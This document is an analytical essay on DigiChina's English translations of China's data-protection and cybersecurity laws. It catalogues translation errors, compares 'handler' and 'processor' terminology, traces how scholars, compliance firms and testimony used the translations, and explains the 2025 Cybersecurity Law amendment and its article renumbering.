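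Nikkei Asia's *China's new law restricts transfer of personal data abroad* also reported that the draft would let Beijing "retaliate". But DigiChina already had better wording for similar clauses. Its July 2020 translation of the draft Data Security Law has "corresponding measures", and its June 2021 translation of the final version has "reciprocal measures" for the same Chinese phrase used in Article 43 of the final privacy law. The privacy law translations kept "retaliatory" because each one started from the one before.

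On September 3, 2021, DigiChina restored the word "collective" to its translation of Article 13. The Chinese text refers to a collective contract, which an employer makes with its workforce as a whole. Legislators had added this limit just before the vote. Without the word, an employer reading the English could have concluded that an ordinary employment contract was enough to justify using staff data without consent.

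Two corrections concern definitions in Article 73. In the October translation, computer programs "analyze, assess, and decide" a person's habits and finances, which wrongly suggested that the software decides what those habits are. The August 22 correction separates analyzing the person from making the decision that follows. On September 7, DigiChina added the missing words "and handling methods" to the definition of a handler. A handler decides both why and how to use personal information, but the incomplete version implied that deciding why was enough.

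### Errors that remain

DigiChina has not revised its translation of the privacy law since September 7, 2021, and several mistakes remain. Article 22 covers companies that receive personal information through a merger or bankruptcy. In the translation, a recipient that wants to use the data for a new purpose must "notify the individual again", but the Chinese text requires it to obtain consent again. The October translation had both requirements, so the translators probably deleted the consent requirement instead of the notice requirement when they revised it in April.

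The English translation of Article 28 still defines sensitive information partly by the risk of "grave harm" to personal safety or property. The October draft said "grave" (严重, *yánzhòng*), but the legislature removed the word. A company relying on the English would set the threshold too high and could leave some sensitive data without extra protection.

The English translation of Article 42 has contained a mistake since October 2020. The article lets the Cyberspace Administration restrict or forbid the supply of personal information to foreign organizations that harm Chinese citizens' rights or national security. In the English, the agency may put them on a list and "issue a warning", but the Chinese, 予以公告 (*yǔyǐ gōnggào*), means that it announces the listing publicly. A foreign company relying on the translation might expect only a private warning.

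The worst error is in DigiChina's translation of Article 46 of the Data Security Law, which sets penalties for companies that illegally send important data abroad. The translation omits the higher range of fines for serious cases, so it gives a maximum corporate fine of 1 million yuan. The Chinese text printed below it allows up to 10 million yuan.

### "Handler" or "processor"

DigiChina translates 处理 (*chǔlǐ*) as "handling", while many other English versions use "processing". In a note to its translation of the Data Security Law, DigiChina explains that it reserves "processing" for 加工 (*jiāgōng*), a narrower word. Both laws list 加工 as one kind of 处理, along with collection, storage and transmission, so if both words were translated as "processing", the definition would list processing as a kind of processing. DigiChina adds that the recent Chinese legal use of 处理 differs from "data processing"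 in other jurisdictions.

The greater danger is the word for the responsible party, 个人信息处理者 (*gèrén xìnxī chǔlǐzhě*). Under the GDPR, a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" works on the controller's behalf. The Chinese term sounds like "processor" but means something close to "controller". The Chinese legal term for a GDPR processor is 受托人 (*shòutuōrén*), which DigiChina translates as "entrusted person". The NPC Standing Committee Gazette confirms this distinction, showing that in April 2021 some legislators and experts pointed out that a party entrusted with data was not a 处理者 under the law but should still have to protect it. The final law requires entrusted parties to keep the data secure and help the handler (处理者) meet its obligations.

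Suppose a German retailer hires a cloud company to store its Chinese customers' records. The retailer decides what the records are for and how to use them, so it must justify their use, assess the risks of sensitive data and report leaks. If the translation assigns these duties to the "processor", a European lawyer could tell the retailer that most of them belong to the cloud company. The cloud company might then seek consent from people it has no relationship with.

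Xinhua and CYRILLA use "processor", and Hunton uses "data processor". The law firm Bird & Bird also uses "processors", but gives the European equivalent in *The Gloves Are Off! China’s Personal Information Protection Law was Passed* (2021). Future of Privacy Forum uses "handlers", as DigiChina does.

"Handler" avoids the false match with European law, but it can also mislead readers. In everyday English, the cloud company handles the retailer's records, but under Chinese law it is not their handler. Readers need the definition in Article 73 to see that the handler is whoever makes the decisions. That definition applies only to the privacy law. The Data Security Law also imposes duties on "handlers" of important data but never defines them, so a cloud company storing such data cannot assume it is exempt because its customer makes the decisions.

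## Who used the translations, and what they changed

There is clear evidence that people used DigiChina's translations, weaker evidence that the translations changed what readers believed about Chinese law, and almost none that they changed policy.

### Where the translations turn up

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers DigiChina's translation of the Personal Information Protection Law in its resource center. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, in *In Their Own Words*, calls the project "of great use to the China research community" and links to nine DigiChina translations, including the Cybersecurity Law and the June 2019 draft on exporting personal information. The Australian National University archived DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (2016)* in November 2022. Its catalog dates the document to 2016, the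 year the law was passed, although DigiChina did not exist yet.

NPC Observer is a weaker case. It supplied the Chinese draft of the Data Security Law that DigiChina translated in 2020, but its page on the Cybersecurity Law does not mention DigiChina by name.

Compliance staff also use the translation. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches each article of the Cybersecurity Law to security controls that a company might already have. It names DigiChina's page as its source and reprints the English translation article by article. The mapping is dated March 27, 2026, almost three months after an amended law took effect, but it still follows the 2016 text and numbering.

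Scholars quote the translations too. *An Alternate Vision* (2021), a student note in the Columbia Journal of Transnational Law, takes its English text of the Cybersecurity Law from DigiChina. Its footnote credits the translation to Creemers and others, though the translation itself lists no translator. The note repeats DigiChina's mistranslation of two critical sectors as "power" and "traffic". Webster used the same two words when he testified in Washington in 2018.

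A citation does not prove that a writer worked from the translation. Aynne Kokas, a media scholar at the University of Virginia, cites DigiChina's translation of the final text in *China's 2021 Data Security Law*. But she says Article 35 restricts handing data to foreign authorities and Article 46 punishes violations. These provisions are Articles 36 and 48 in the final law, and her notes to that passage cite a draft.

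The clearest official use is Webster's June 2018 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He said he would have "precious little to offer" without DigiChina's contributors, and he explained the Cybersecurity Law using the six systems that Triolo and colleagues had proposed. Webster was DigiChina's coordinating editor, so he was presenting his own project's work. Nigel Cory's 2026 testimony to the same commission is better evidence of outside use, because he relied on Horsley's DigiChina analysis to explain what kind of body the Cyberspace Administration is.

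None of these users says how many people opened the texts. The 800 academic citations that DigiChina reports are for Creemers's older database.

### Competing agencies or state control

Secure Controls Framework reprints the Cybersecurity Law but does not assess it carefully. It calls the law "nothing more than an insincere façade" for Communist Party power and suggests that Western companies consider not complying.

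One of the mapping's complaints comes from the translation. DigiChina's English version of Article 3 says that the state "establishes a complete system to safeguard cybersecurity", which the mapping calls "factually incorrect" because the law lacks detailed requirements. But the Chinese phrase, 建立健全 (*jiànlì jiànquán*), is a stock expression for setting something up and improving it, and CSET translates it as "establishes and improves". The article states an aim and does not claim that the system is complete.

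By contrast, DigiChina contributor Webster told the commission that the Chinese government was "far from monolithic". Security officials were in constant tension with those responsible for economic development, and large technology companies influenced some rules. European privacy law had also shaped China's emerging rules, and the American decision to cut off the telecoms company ZTE from US components had strengthened Beijing's wish to make its own. Webster thought nobody could stop China's drive for technological independence, but foreign governments could affect how it proceeded.

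Kokas emphasizes the state's power. In *Trafficking Data* (2022), she argues that the movement of data from the United States to China threatens digital sovereignty around the world. She calls this "data trafficking" because it often happens without people's express consent. She also criticizes the United States for leaving much of data protection to companies. Kokas worries about investments that would be hard to reverse. For example, Syngenta, a subsidiary of the state-owned ChemChina, ran a farm management system that covered more than 10.5 million acres of American land in 2021.

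Kokas also sees rivalry inside the Chinese state. In her article on the Data Security Law, she predicts "turf wars" over data, in which rich and technically skilled agencies will be ahead of the rest. Her example is the car industry, which had its own data rules within weeks of the law taking effect. Her disagreement with DigiChina is therefore narrower than it first appears. In her account, the agencies compete over access to data that the state already claims the right to control.

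*Aynne Kokas's Trafficking Data* (Weinstein, Schaefer and colleagues, 2023) contains three specialists' reviews of Kokas's book and her reply. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, challenged the book's claim that the Cybersecurity Law makes companies store data on government-run servers. No Chinese data law requires this. Some companies must keep certain data in China, but they can use private servers and often do.

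Schaefer thought Kokas had confused this duty with a separate restriction on foreign ownership of data centers, which requires foreign cloud companies to work with a Chinese partner. Microsoft and Amazon chose private partners, while Apple chose a state-owned one. Schaefer conceded that the state can more easily reach data stored in China, and that large private data centers often have ties to local governments or state investors.

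Schaefer was right about the servers. DigiChina's 2018 translation of Article 37 requires storage in mainland China but does not specify who must own the equipment. Kokas made the ownership claim in her article on the Data Security Law and again in the book, although the free, accurate translation had been online for more than three years. Her reply to the reviewers does not address the claim.

Triolo, another of the reviewers, quoted Article 28, on assistance to police and security agencies, from the DigiChina translation, which his footnote credits to Creemers, Webster and himself. He accepted that the article could let the government compel companies to cooperate, but said it was unclear whether "technical support" covered encryption keys or real-time data. He noted that China had never published implementing rules for its national security or intelligence laws. He thought the data laws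 had mainly domestic aims, such as finding out what data the large platforms held. Part of his review argues against other people, and he says several times that the book does not make the claim he is rebutting.

Kokas quoted the same passage in her reply but drew the opposite conclusion. She argued that if the law is too vague for anyone to measure the risk, other countries should take precautions before harm occurs, as many do with climate change. She also defended her account of censorship on the messaging app WeChat. Schaefer had cited a report by the research group Citizen Lab that found no censorship of messages between users outside China. Kokas pointed out that, according to the same report, an account first registered with a mainland phone number remains subject to censorship after its owner switches to a foreign one, which would affect many students and emigrants.

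They disagreed about what to assume when a law does not address a question, which no translation can settle. Neither disputed the English wording of Article 28. Triolo is right that the article does not require companies to hand over data in bulk. He is less convincing when he says that the Chinese government has the same access to data as law enforcement elsewhere. He admits that the Communist Party may investigate people for acts that are not crimes in other countries, and that nobody knows how often this happens.

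Triolo also wrote that the two 2021 laws give the police and security services no new authority to obtain company data. This understates the change, because the Data Security Law sets fines for companies that refuse to cooperate when those agencies collect data. Kokas's case for caution is reasonable, but her mistake about the servers weakens it, because precautions based on a nonexistent rule may not address the rules actually in force.

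### Policy

Showing that DigiChina changed policy would require evidence that a decision went differently because an official had read its work. Webster's testimony shows only that the commissioners heard his argument. China suspended its draft export rules soon after DigiChina answered the American filing at the World Trade Organization, but DigiChina attributed the suspension to pressure from foreign governments.

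The impressions of two specialists offer limited evidence that the translations had not changed the debate in Washington. Emily Weinstein, the third reviewer of Kokas's book, called the March 2023 congressional hearing on TikTok an "ill-informed spectacle". Members asked whether the app was listening to Americans through their home Wi-Fi, although free translations of all three laws had by then been available for 19 months. Schaefer thought many American policymakers were too eager to accept alarming claims without checking the footnotes.

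### The law in court

An English translation of a statute gives readers its text but doesn't show how officials apply it. *An Alternate Vision* examined about 200 judgments that mention the Cybersecurity Law, downloaded from the official court website in September 2020. About 145 were civil cases, 29 were administrative and 24 were criminal. In about 50 of the 200, the court itself cited the law in its holding.

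Six of the administrative rulings cited the law in the holding, and the people who had sued the government lost all six. One man had received 15 days' detention for WeChat messages that included a threat to oppose Xi Jinping sooner or later. Another had received ten days for posting a video of someone injured while the local government demolished property. He argued that Article 12 protected his right to use networks "in accordance with the law", but the court ignored the argument.

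DigiChina's translation makes Article 12 look less threatening than it is. In the translation, the article forbids inciting "subversion of national sovereignty", and the Columbia note quotes this wording. The Chinese, 颠覆国家政权 (*diānfù guójiā zhèngquán*), means subversion of state power, which is also the name of a serious crime that prosecutors have used against dissidents.

Plaintiffs did better against companies, winning 19 of about 32 civil cases in which the court relied on the law. Many of the cases depended on the real-name rule in Article 24. Chinese courts used this rule to compensate victims, though a foreign reader might see it only as a surveillance tool. When an anonymous user defamed someone or copied their work, the court could hold the website liable for failing to record who the user was. One business directory had to pay 40,000 yuan and apologize after it listed a competitor's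 representative under another company's name without checking.

The criminal cases mostly concerned stolen personal data. One defendant received three years in prison for imitating an education website to collect the details of more than 8,000 people. Courts also clarified the definition of personal information, ruling that it covered mobile numbers and email addresses with their passwords.

The judgments generally cited the Cybersecurity Law together with other laws. The police had based the detention over the Xi messages partly on a 2005 public order law, so someone who had read only the Cybersecurity Law would not have known the full legal basis for the detention.

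The sample has large gaps. Courts can withhold judgments, and several of the cases have since disappeared from the website. Police and regulators also do much of their enforcement without going to court. *An Alternate Vision* found only two main cases involving foreign parties, and the court did not rely on the Cybersecurity Law in either. The study therefore provides little evidence about the export rules that worried foreign companies most.

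DigiChina's contributors knew that the text of the laws did not fully show how they worked in practice. Webster told the commission in 2018 that companies sometimes reached informal understandings with officials to get around troublesome rules. The project has also written about enforcement, including the Cyberspace Administration's sudden review of the ride-hailing company DiDi in July 2021, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion in New York.

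### The 2025 amendment

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on October 28, 2025, effective January 1, 2026. A new Article 3 places cybersecurity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. A new Article 20 promises state support for AI research, training data and computing power, along with ethical norms and closer monitoring of risks. According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, some legislators, local governments and members of the public had asked for the law to address AI.

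The amendment also raised penalties. Under the old Article 59, an ordinary network operator that neglected its security duties faced a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026). The maximum is now 2 million yuan if the consequences are grave, such as a large-scale data leak. The maximum for operators of critical information infrastructure rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan. The amendment extended the law's coverage from foreign attacks on critical information infrastructure to any foreign activity that endangers China's cybersecurity.

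Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* says that network operators' obligations did not change. DigiChina's 2018 translation is therefore still a fair guide to those obligations, but a poor one to the consequences of breaching them. Its article numbers are also out of date, because the amendment added two articles and renumbered the later ones.

| Subject | Number in the 2016 law | Number since January 2026 | What the old number now covers |
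|---|---|---|---|
| Graded protection scheme | 21 | 23 | Public education about cybersecurity |
| Assistance to police and security agencies | 28 | 30 | Security testing and the publication of vulnerabilities |
| Scope of critical information infrastructure | 31 | 33 | Cooperation among network operators |
| Security review of purchases | 35 | 37 | Building critical infrastructure to be reliable and secure |
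| Data localization and exports | 37 | 39 | Security review of purchases |

The change in the last row is the most likely to confuse readers. English commentary has for years used "Article 37" to mean data localization, but in the current law Article 37 is the rule on purchasing.

DigiChina does not appear to have translated the amended law. Its front page listed no such translation in June 2026. NPC Observer lists an English version of the first proposed amendments, from September 2022, but only Chinese texts for the two versions that the legislature reviewed in 2025.

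Other publishers have filled the gap. LexisNexis China published an English version, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)*. Mok's *PRC Cybersecurity Law (Revised)* (2025) covered the new law for China Law & Practice subscribers two weeks before it took effect. CSET published a free translation on April 14, 2026.

CSET sends readers to DigiChina for the 2016 text and for a discussion of "cyber superpower", but links to China's official English translation of the Personal Information Protection Law. CSET's version has at least one mistake in the new numbering. Its Article 36 requires operators of critical information infrastructure to also follow Article 21, which is now about public education. It should refer to Article 23, on the graded protection scheme.

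ClinRegs, a site about clinical research rules that the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases runs, has a Google machine translation that gets that number right. But the translation contains stranger mistakes, apparently because the software translated line by line. In Article 4 it turns "active utilization" into "actively benefiting the people". In Article 8 it adds a commitment to "a community with a shared future for mankind", one of Xi Jinping's foreign policy slogans, which is not in the law.
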